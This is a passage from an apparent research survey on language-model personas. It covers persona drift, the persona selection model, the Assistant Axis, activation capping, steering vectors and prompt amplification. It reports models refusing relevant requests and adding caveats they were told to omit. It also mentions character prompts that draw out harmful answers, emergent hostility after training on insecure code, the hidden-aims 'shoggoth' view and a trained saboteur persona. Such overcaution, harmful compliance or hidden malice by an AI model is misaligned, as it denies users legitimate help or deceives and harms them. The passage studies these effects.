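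The experiment shows that an agent with Paul's history in its context can hold a sensible conversation and still identify itself as Claude instead of speaking as Paul. It covers only one model and one kind of software. Removing the persona left the coding tool's own system prompt, over 27,000 characters long, in place. The agent may have followed that text, so the result does not prove that it fell back on its training. Developers should check what the system prompt contains on every turn, since the visible conversation may not reveal that the persona has gone.

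### Where conversations between models end up

When models talk only to each other, their conversations can settle into a style that depends more on the model than on the topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented each reply's meaning numerically and subtracted the average for its topic. When models debated themselves, their replies started in a region shared by all the models, then moved towards a region typical of each model. Ko and Geiping call such a region an attractor, after the states that physical systems tend to return to. The pattern was similar when they replaced the supporter and opponent roles with neutral ones, and when they repeated the runs.

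One of their measures adds little to this evidence, and the repeated runs are more convincing. They divide the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies, and count any result above 1 as separation. Two groups that overlap completely would also score above 1, because the distance between them includes the spread of both.

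In debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little and passed on habits such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping mention a well-known extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. In at least 90% of its conversations with itself, the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

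### Comparing the explanations

Equally long conversations don't weaken a persona equally, so attention decay that depends on length alone can't fully explain the drift. Goal-oriented dialogues weakened personas more than interviews with the same number of tokens, and coding sessions shifted most models more than filler did. Message labels also matter. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) compared a standard transcript of a conversation between two models with one that labeled each message as the reading model's own or its partner's. The new labels reduced drift in all three models tested, and human reviewers no longer found cases of a model echoing its partner. None of these experiments measured attention, however. Attention also depends on content and labels, so content and labels could still affect the persona through it.

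According to the log-odds model of evidence, each recipe that a model writes in its usual voice makes the next reply more likely to come from the default assistant. This would explain why a persona is harder to maintain in goal-oriented dialogues and why Llama 2 took on its partner's instructions. It could also explain why a conversation about Paul protected him. The interviews count against this account, because replies in character should have strengthened the persona, but it faded. Drift in coding sessions also didn't grow with session length, although later evidence may add less than earlier evidence. Paul's case can't test whether evidence accumulates, because a single heartbeat caused every session to fail.

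Leins and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and please them, may pull models away from personas that depart from social expectations. Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because personas faded in *Persistent Personas?* even though the user messages came from a fixed list, regardless of what the model wrote. No experiment described here compared an agreeable partner with a critical one, so how much sycophancy contributes, if at all, is unknown.

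The idea that models return to their default persona describes where they end up better than it explains why they move. It fits the fictional characters well, and Ko and Geiping cite work that measures drift inside models along a direction called the Assistant Axis. But models in coding sessions move away from the default assistant, so long conversations don't always lead back to it.

Repeating a persona just before a reply would help if the model's attention to the original prompt had weakened, but it would also help by adding evidence for the persona, so the success of reminders can't show which explanation is right. A better test could be to replace some of the model's earlier in-character replies with default ones, keep the user's messages and the conversation's length the same, and see whether the persona fades faster.

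## What holds a model to its default persona?

A model playing Lestat answers more like the default assistant after a hundred rounds of conversation, yet a long coding session can make a model act less like it. Explaining both requires understanding what the default persona is and how firmly training fixes it. Some researchers have proposed a theory of how post-training produces the assistant, and others have looked for the assistant in models' activations.

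### One character among many

Under the persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, much more likely and fills in its traits. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

They do not claim that the idea is new. Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus both described language models as simulators of characters in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots' behaviour as role play in 2023. In 2021, researchers had already turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Under the mixture argument, those conversations were evidence that a helpful character was speaking, and post-training would have a similar but lasting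 effect.

The theory also predicts that training a model to give a certain response to a request will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. This could explain why models that researchers trained to write insecure code also expressed hostility towards people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the wider hostility did not appear, although the code was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues argue that the request made the code evidence of obedience rather than malice. A simpler possibility is that these examples change the model less, since a model that already writes insecure code on request has little to learn from them.

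Another experiment is harder to explain without the idea of a character. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it replied in German.

Assistants also make claims that fit a human character better than a computer program. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such statements, but they are common in pretraining text.

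### What post-training adds

If post-training mostly selects from what a model has already learned, base models should contain much of the assistant's machinery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits taken from early in pretraining still steered the same traits after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotional content as accurately from base models' activations as from those of post-trained models. Both papers present their findings as support for the persona selection model. But post-training could preserve a model's representations of traits and emotions while changing how the model uses them, so these results alone do not show that post-training selects a character.

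Some of the assistant's habits also emerge with very little training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B followed misleading cues in a question. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such cues, the base model followed the cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. On questions where a post-trained model follows the cue, merely placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%.

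Even so, the selection step matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added material about a desired persona to the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training.

### How much the theory explains

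*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that a strong form of the theory would imply that all of an assistant's behaviour could be understood by studying its base model. Marks and colleagues do not go that far. They mention comparisons that found features specific to post-trained models, many related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one comparison, such features made up less than 1% of the total. Features inherited from pretraining may also be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would tend to find evidence for the theory and miss evidence against it.

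Some model behaviour doesn't seem to belong to any character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and meaningless strings of text, much like those that Bhargava and colleagues found by search, can make them abandon trained behaviour. Marks and colleagues explain such cases as the model failing to portray the Assistant, as when a novelist's ignorance makes a clever character say something silly. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and one can attribute most other behaviour to poor execution.

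They are also unsure whether all of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. At one extreme, the model may have aims of its own and wear the Assistant as a mask, a view called the "shoggoth" after a fictional monster. At the other, the model may have no aims of its own and run characters as an operating system runs programs. An intermediate possibility is that post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing which character to run.

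Their example of such a mechanism is a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is therefore not lying. The answers would be the same, so a developer could not use them to tell which had happened.

One test raises doubts about treating a post-trained model as purely a predictor of text. The experimenters wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. In one version, heads led to an innocuous task that the model usually prefers, and tails to a harmful one. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions, its base model typically gave heads and tails about the same probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected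 text that was supposed to come from the user. Marks and colleagues think this could mean that the model has adopted those preferences as its own, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters it simulates.

The Assistant may also be a poorly defined character. Ko and Geiping summarise an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that post-training describes the assistant incompletely and inconsistently, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. Such a character would be easy to steer in different directions.

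### Finding the assistant in a model's activations

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) locates the default persona by comparing it with 275 other roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and beehive, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses for each role. A judge model discarded responses that did not take on the role and separated full role-play from partial role-play, in which the role-playing model still called itself an AI. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining responses, usually at a middle layer, to get a role vector, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal state in that role.

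They analysed the role vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, depending on the model. The first direction was very similar in all three models, with consultants, reviewers and evaluators at one end and characters such as ghosts and bards at the other. The default assistant was near the consultants' end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

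Part of this result may come from the method. The analysis included vectors from partial role-play, which by definition mixes the assistant with another character, so some of the variation was bound to be between more and less assistant-like responses. But the researchers defined the Assistant Axis without those vectors, by subtracting the average of the full role-play vectors from the default assistant's average activation. The axis still pointed in much the same direction as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

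Steering the models' activations along the axis changed their behaviour. The researchers chose 50 roles, such as economist and debugger, that models normally play while still calling themselves AI systems. When steered away from the assistant, the models took on the roles more fully. Qwen, playing an economist, said it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, whatever the role. Steering away from the assistant can therefore improve persona adherence, but steering too far may replace the assigned character with another.

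Steering towards the assistant made models safer. Without steering, prompts that assigned a character likely to comply with harmful requests led to harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases. Steering reduced these rates significantly, and the models usually still answered, but harmlessly. The same direction also influences how fully a model takes on a role such as economist, so weakening the default persona to improve role-play can also make the model less resistant to harmful roles.

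The axis seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues took it from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the corresponding base models, and had those models complete phrases such as "My job is to". The base models wrote more about being therapists or consultants and less about religious purposes. This fits the persona selection model well, because the axis was already linked to helpful people before the models were trained as AI assistants.

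### When a model moves away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues next tracked the three models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, particularly when the user shared painful feelings or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

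A statistical model using only the latest user message could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. Much of what looks like a slow slide as a conversation about feelings becomes more intense may therefore be a direct response to the user's latest message. In one example, Qwen had taken on a criminal role, but a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the assistant's usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. This suggests that the default persona can return, though much of the change was due to the user's messages.

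The stability in coding conversations seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, who found that most models became less assistant-like in coding sessions. But Ding and colleagues often used far longer sessions, and they interrupted the work to ask questions such as which programming language the model liked best. Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding conversation. A model could stay near the assistant end while fixing a bug and still answer a personal question differently afterwards. The two studies also used mostly different models, so this explanation remains untested.

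Distance from the assistant was moderately correlated with harmful answers to a later question (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since a demon gave harmful answers more often than an angel that was about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the default persona seems to make harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

### Keeping activations within a range

To stop models from drifting too far, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. Ordinary steering adds the same vector all the time, whereas capping acts only when the activation h falls below a threshold τ on the Assistant Axis v:

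h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, the term ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis. Suppose the threshold is 10. At a position of 14, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At a position of 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the activation back to 10. The activation's components perpendicular to the axis stay the same.

The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the role-based prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using results from these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. In replayed conversations with simulated users in distress, the capped models stopped encouraging isolation and suggested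 contact with other people.

None of the four tests measured how well the capped models play a character. Qwen still accepted the criminal role under the cap but steered the conversation towards legal alternatives, which would spoil a crime story. A developer might want the cap in a general chatbot but not in a tool for novelists.

### Do different personas share preferences?

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, but not how much of the model works differently once it has moved. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated this by studying how models choose between tasks. They repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and recorded which one it chose to do. From these choices, they calculated a score for each task that reflected how strongly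 the model preferred it. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that estimates the score from the model's activations x:

estimated score = w · x + b

The list of numbers w is also a direction in the model's activations, which the researchers call the preference vector. They trained the probe only on the default assistant, then applied it while the model played six other personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a villain, and an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences.

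The probe predicted all six personas' choices better than the assistant's own preferences did, which it should not have done if it had learned only what the assistant likes. When the villain persona was active, the probe's estimates partly shifted toward the villain's preferences. Those preferences had a correlation of 0.24 with the probe's estimates, but −0.15 with the assistant's preferences.

The adjustment was far from complete. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the other personas and applied it to the rest. On average, the probes' estimates correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona used in training and only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing.

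Steering had a much clearer effect. The researchers added the assistant's preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. On average across the six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time when they subtracted the vector and about 95% of the time when they added it.

Two results count against the idea that the vector represents compliance with the persona prompt. Strengthening it did make the villain crueller in open-ended conversation, which fits that idea. But if the vector made the model follow the prompt more closely, it should always have pushed the villain towards harmful tasks, yet the villain chose a harmless task when the researchers added the vector to that task. The probe also worked on versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose personas came from further training, with no persona prompt to comply with.

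This is good evidence against simple compliance with the persona, but adding the vector to a task might just mark that task as the one to carry out. This would work for any persona without affecting what the persona values. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instruction following or on how prominent a task is in the context.

A prompted persona most likely changes what the model rates highly while leaving part of the rating mechanism in place. The probes' errors leaned towards the mathematician's preferences at least as much as towards the assistant's, which is evidence against the idea that the assistant persona remains beneath every other persona.

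It is also unclear how widely the result applies. Steering did not work in the much larger Qwen 3.5 122B. When the researchers trained that model to be a sadist, the assistant's probe could barely predict its preferences (a correlation of −0.10). Further training may therefore replace more of the model than a prompt does, though the Llama versions show that this doesn't always happen.

### Following a description and learning from examples

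Studies seem to disagree about whether post-training makes other personas harder to play by concentrating a model on one character. Liu and colleagues found that models with preference training expressed an assigned opinion more reliably than models without it, although their statements were less varied. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite, that post-training makes models worse at adapting to the context.

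The two studies measure different abilities. Liu and colleagues stated an opinion and checked whether the model argued for it. Sorensen and colleagues studied what they call in-context steerability, the ability to infer an unfamiliar pattern from the prompt and adjust probabilities to match. For example, the model sees several of a person's survey answers and has to predict the next one. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish this from using examples to elicit a skill the model already has, such as translation.

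They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks that require in-context steerability, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On tests of general skills, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so post-training had not generally made it harder to bring out existing skills with examples.

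The study also measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, so lower values are better. The table shows the results for predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The last column is for the training method Sorensen and colleagues propose.

| Model and measure | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning |
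|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loss | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3 14B, accuracy | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, loss | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loss | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |

The main problem on this task after post-training was overconfidence. Accuracy fell only slightly, but loss rose sharply in Gemma and Qwen. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability Gemma assigned to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%.

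A simple example shows why a test of stated opinions would miss this. Suppose a person's earlier answers make a "yes" 60% likely. A model that predicts "yes" with 60% confidence has an average loss of 0.67. A model that predicts it with 99% confidence is right just as often but has an average loss of 1.85. If the prompt states that the person would say yes, however, the second model's confidence is an advantage. This is the difference between responsiveness and fidelity described earlier, and post-training can improve one while harming the other.

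The persona selection model is compatible with both results. A helpful assistant argues for a view when a user asks it to, so making the Assistant more likely also makes the model better at following such requests. But a model that has settled on one way of answering may be slow to infer someone else's from examples. Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training may create strong priors that examples cannot easily override. They did not test this explanation, and they also list too much training on tasks with a single right answer as a possible cause.

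Models that follow instructions better still don't drop every habit when told to. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) tested six models and found that their failures to hold back were concentrated in "too-much assistant" behaviour, most consistently in adding caveats after being told not to.

### Training a model to adapt

Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model and trains it on many small prediction tasks. Each training sequence contains a task description, followed by several examples from the same source in random order. The source might be one person's survey answers or random draws from a set of numbers. The model learns to predict only the outputs, not the description or the questions. It has to predict the first output from the description alone, which rewards it for spreading probability over all plausible answers. For later outputs, it can also use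 the earlier examples, which rewards it for updating its predictions. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to rely on the examples.

The data come from more than 40 sources, and the test tasks come from sources not used in training. Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, it mostly matched the base models. It did much better when a task had many valid answers and the prompt contained only a description. In 100 attempts, Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary post-trained version.

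Spectrum Tuning can also repair the damage done by ordinary post-training. Averaged over models and tasks, the post-trained models' multiple-choice loss was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum Tuning models. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the post-trained models reduced the ratio to 1.08, lower than the base models' 1.19.

It is less clear how much the variety of the training tasks contributes. The researchers also trained models on 3,900 general-skills sequences in the same format. Multiple-choice loss was the same as with 3,900 sequences from the full collection, so the format alone may account for much of that improvement. The full collection did help models match the spread of people's answers and produce a wider range of valid answers.

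The resulting models generally score lower than ordinary post-trained models on standard tests and often ignore requirements such as answering in five words, so they are not replacements for a chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues think giving the single best reply and representing a range of people may conflict so fundamentally that developers need a separate model for each. In the meantime, they suggest that base models may be the better choice for simulating a particular person with well-judged confidence. But companies often restrict access to the base models behind their products, and the researchers leave open whether a company could offer a highly steerable model while maintaining its safety constraints.

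## What works when a prompt is not enough?

Spectrum Tuning requires retraining a model, which is a lot of work if the goal is only to have it speak convincingly as a six-year-old. Less drastic methods amplify a prompt's effect, change the model's activations while it writes, or train a small addition to its weights. They all need more access to the model than a chat window provides, and none of them beats a good prompt on every task.

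### Amplifying a system prompt

Dong and colleagues run the model twice for every token, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". The user's message and the reply so far are the same in both runs. The method then combines the two sets of logits z:

new logits = z(custom) + α · [z(custom) − z(default)]

The difference in brackets is what the custom prompt changes, and α, the system prompt strength, sets how much of that change to add again. At α = 0, the model follows the custom prompt as usual.

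Suppose a model playing a six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron and can begin its answer with one of only two tokens, "1538" or "Dunno".

| | Default prompt | Child prompt (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "1538" | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Logit of "Dunno" | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Probability of "1538" | 99.8% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.2% |

The child prompt lowers the log odds of the figure from 6 to 2, but the model still gives the figure most of the time. Each unit of α lowers the log odds by another 4. If the child prompt had changed neither logit, no value of α would have made a difference.

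A high α can also promote tokens that fit neither prompt. Suppose the example also included a nonsense token with a logit of −3 under the default prompt and 1 under the child prompt. At α = 1, its logit would be 5 and "Dunno" would still be the most probable token, but at α = 2, its logit would be 9 and it would overtake "Dunno".

### Five benchmarks and their costs

Dong and colleagues tested the method on five open models, using five benchmarks. IFEval checks whether the model meets requirements such as a minimum length. OffTopicEval gives the model a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and tests whether it answers relevant requests and refuses others. The third benchmark is Miehling and colleagues' set of yes/no questions, scored here by adding the positive and negative steerability indices, so the maximum is about 1. In the fourth, the model solves maths problems as a strong or weak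 student, and in the fifth, it writes like people of different ages. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-14B.

| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict accuracy | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Relevant requests accepted | 88.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| Off-topic requests refused | 33.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% |
| Steerability with one statement | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Correct answers as a strong student | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
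| Correct answers as a weak student | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Average error in reading level (school grades) | 3.36 | 2.09 | 1.78 |

The weak student changed most, falling 80 points at α = 2. Part of that decline probably comes from general damage to the model's mathematical ability, since the strong student also lost 17 points, but this damage is much too small to explain the whole fall. At α = 1, the weak student got most problems wrong while the strong student lost only 2.5 points. Some models needed less steering. Olmo-3.1-32B's weak student already failed most problems with ordinary prompting, and Llama 3.1 8B answered only 43.0% correctly at α = 0.

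A lower score does not always mean a better imitation. Few real pupils would get 89% of these problems wrong, and the experiment did not test whether the mistakes resembled those of real pupils. The average error in reading level also obscures a large error for Qwen's six-year-old persona, which should have written at grade 2 but still wrote at grade 6.3 or 6.6 at α = 2, depending on the wording of the prompt.

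On IFEval, α = 1 improved strict accuracy in all five models. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points, but the figures in their results table average 3.1. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than without amplification. The researchers recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only when the prompt conflicts strongly with the helpful assistant.

The text also contradicts the results table on OffTopicEval. Dong and colleagues write that models continued to accept relevant requests at higher strengths, but the table shows that acceptance fell in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it dropped from 98.9% to 43.9% at α = 2, so a medical assistant built this way would refuse more than half of the relevant questions it received.

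Replacing the default prompt with one that describes an overly helpful assistant largely solved this problem. At α = 3, Llama accepted 96.2% of relevant requests and refused 62.8% of off-topic ones, up from 17.9%. The other four models also accepted more relevant requests than before, but they became less likely to refuse off-topic requests written to trick them into answering. Using the default prompt for comparison had made all five models more likely to refuse such requests. Which comparison prompt is better therefore depends on whether wrongly refusing users or deliberate misuse is the bigger worry.

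Amplification also made the wording of a prompt matter less. Across five versions of the same IFEval instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B's strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% at α = 1. The method roughly doubles the computation and requires the model's logits, which a chat window does not provide.

### Refining an incongruous persona

Amplification cannot add information that the prompt lacks. If a prompt describes a survey respondent only as a conservative with a certain income, a higher α will make the answers more typical of that description, and so less accurate for someone with unusual views. The dual-stream refinement of Chu and colleagues adds the respondent's earlier survey answers and trains the model to use them.

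The method first represents the persona description and the question in two ways. It keeps their exact words as ordinary tokens, which preserve detail. It also uses a small separate model to summarise their meaning in a single list of numbers, which is meant to stay stable when the wording varies. An adapter converts this list into 32 "soft tokens", which do not correspond to any words and enter the language model alongside the ordinary tokens.

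Training then goes through the respondent's earlier questions one at a time and alternates between two objectives. The first compares the model's internal state with a numerical representation of each answer option. It applies a softmax to the similarities s and penalises the model for giving the respondent's real answer r a low share:

loss = −ln [e^s(r) / Σ e^s(r′)]

The sum covers all options r′. This objective teaches the model which answer belongs to the persona. The second objective trains the soft tokens to make the real answer more probable as text. Finally, the researchers freeze these parts and train the model on the task itself with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

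The table shows the percentage of survey answers that each model predicted correctly. The respondents in the test did not appear in the training data.

| Model | Congruous, prompt only | Congruous, refined | Incongruous, prompt only | Incongruous, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 35.4 | 28.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3 | 39.8 | 27.8 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 8B | 28.5 | 40.6 | 26.8 | 38.2 |

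All three models improved, but slightly more on congruous cases, so the method seems to help with survey answers in general rather than with unusual opinions. Chu and colleagues did not test a plain prompt containing the same earlier answers, so some of the gain may come from those answers alone.

Part of the gain may simply come from the models switching to a more popular option for everybody on politics. Their identical scores of 13.8% with the prompt alone suggest that each model chose one option for everybody. After refinement, Mistral scored 47.2%. When Llama and Qwen saw a single earlier answer, they both averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is what one run at 13.8% and another at 47.2% would produce. Llama's overall politics score of 48.4% is inconsistent with its scores of 17.9% on congruous cases and 12.3% on incongruous ones.

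Chu and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. With the full method, Llama's average accuracy over the seven topics was 40.7%, including the doubtful politics score. Accuracy fell to 27.2% without the objective that compares answer options, and to 38.4% without the one that trains the soft tokens. LoRA alone reached 28.4%, about the same as prompting.

The comparison with other training methods used PersonaChat, a dataset of mostly congruous characters described by short lists of facts. Ordinary LoRA was right 99.9% of the time and dual-stream refinement 97.6%. Two other methods that also used learned soft tokens or personalised training scored 99.6% and 99.8%. Dual-stream refinement produced the most varied text, with 52% of word pairs distinct against 28% for LoRA, but it exaggerated the personas more (0.862 against 0.725). A developer with congruous personas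 could reasonably choose LoRA, which is simpler.

### How a steering vector works

Activation steering does not need a prompt that describes the persona. To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on texts that show a trait and texts that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for texts with and without the trait. While the model writes, the researcher adds the vector to each activation h, multiplied by a chosen strength m:

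h ← h + m · v

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the averages are (5, 1) for cheerful texts and (2, 1) for neutral ones, the vector is their difference, (3, 0). With m = 0.5, an activation of (2, 4) becomes (3.5, 4). The first number moves towards the cheerful average and the second stays the same. A negative m would make the model less cheerful.

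The resulting vector depends on which activations are averaged. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of vector, built from instructions alone, answers alone, or both together. Researchers must also decide whether to average over all the tokens in a text or only some. Two vectors labeled "cheerful" can therefore encode different things, such as being told to be cheerful and writing cheerfully.

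Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, automate the construction of vectors for character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations with and without the trait. Subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a trait, since the position of an activation along it indicates how strongly the trait is present. Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

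### Prompts, vectors and fine-tuning on the same targets

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods by having Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two models. For each concept, the training data contained 72 examples that expressed it and 72 that did not. A model judge scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

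score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A steering method therefore gets no credit for an answer that mentions bridges throughout but ignores the request.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
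| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Prompting ranked first on average, mainly because it led on the larger model. On the smaller model, LoReFT did equally well. The researchers tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model, so its place in the ranking is uncertain. Fine-tuning also had just 72 training examples, and more data might have helped.

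A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector. The method's poor result may be partly due to badly labelled features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used examples to select and label features, and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark.

Making a vector stronger consistently made the answers less relevant. At the earlier layers, too much strength eventually made the concept less present in the answers too. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept using half of the test requests and scored the method on the other half, so badly chosen strengths alone do not explain the low scores.

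A vector that acts equally on every token is a crude substitute for a prompt, whose effect varies from token to token. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates this variation by estimating a separate strength for each token from the model's activations. It compared well with prompting on *AxBench* and on persona steering, but prompting was still better on IFEval, where the instructions are more complex. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that prompting can offer a better balance between control and quality, especially for inserting a concept into text.

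### Broad traits and exact words

Xu and colleagues tested targets closer to a persona than mentioning a bridge in every answer. They divided each target into three levels. For personality, a model might have to express autonomy, express it through self-directed choices, or include the exact word "self-authored". The table gives Gemma 2 9B's personality scores, which are harmonic means like those in *AxBench* but on a scale from 0 to 4.

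| Method | Broad trait | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Difference between averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS (trained steering vector) | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Vectors matched prompts on the broad trait, and the trained vector did best at the second level. On exact wording, the simple vector had no effect. This makes sense because the vector pushes in the same direction at every token, while a required word only has to appear somewhere in the answer, and a prompt can name that word. Across all targets and levels, the prompt with three examples scored 3.12 on this model, against 2.56 for the trained vector and 1.98 for the simple one.

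The simple vector did far better here than in *AxBench*, even allowing for the different scales. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues paired two answers to the same question that differed as little as possible, so most of the difference in activations came from the trait. In *AxBench*, the examples without the concept were answers to different requests, so subtracting their average also captured differences in topic. Character traits may also be easier to steer. Either way, a low score on one benchmark does not mean that steering vectors are useless for personas.

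### When further training is worth the cost

A prompt or steering vector has to be applied again in every conversation, whereas training can make the persona the model's default. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this for 11 personas, including a humorous assistant, a poetic one and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful advice. They trained each persona into three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

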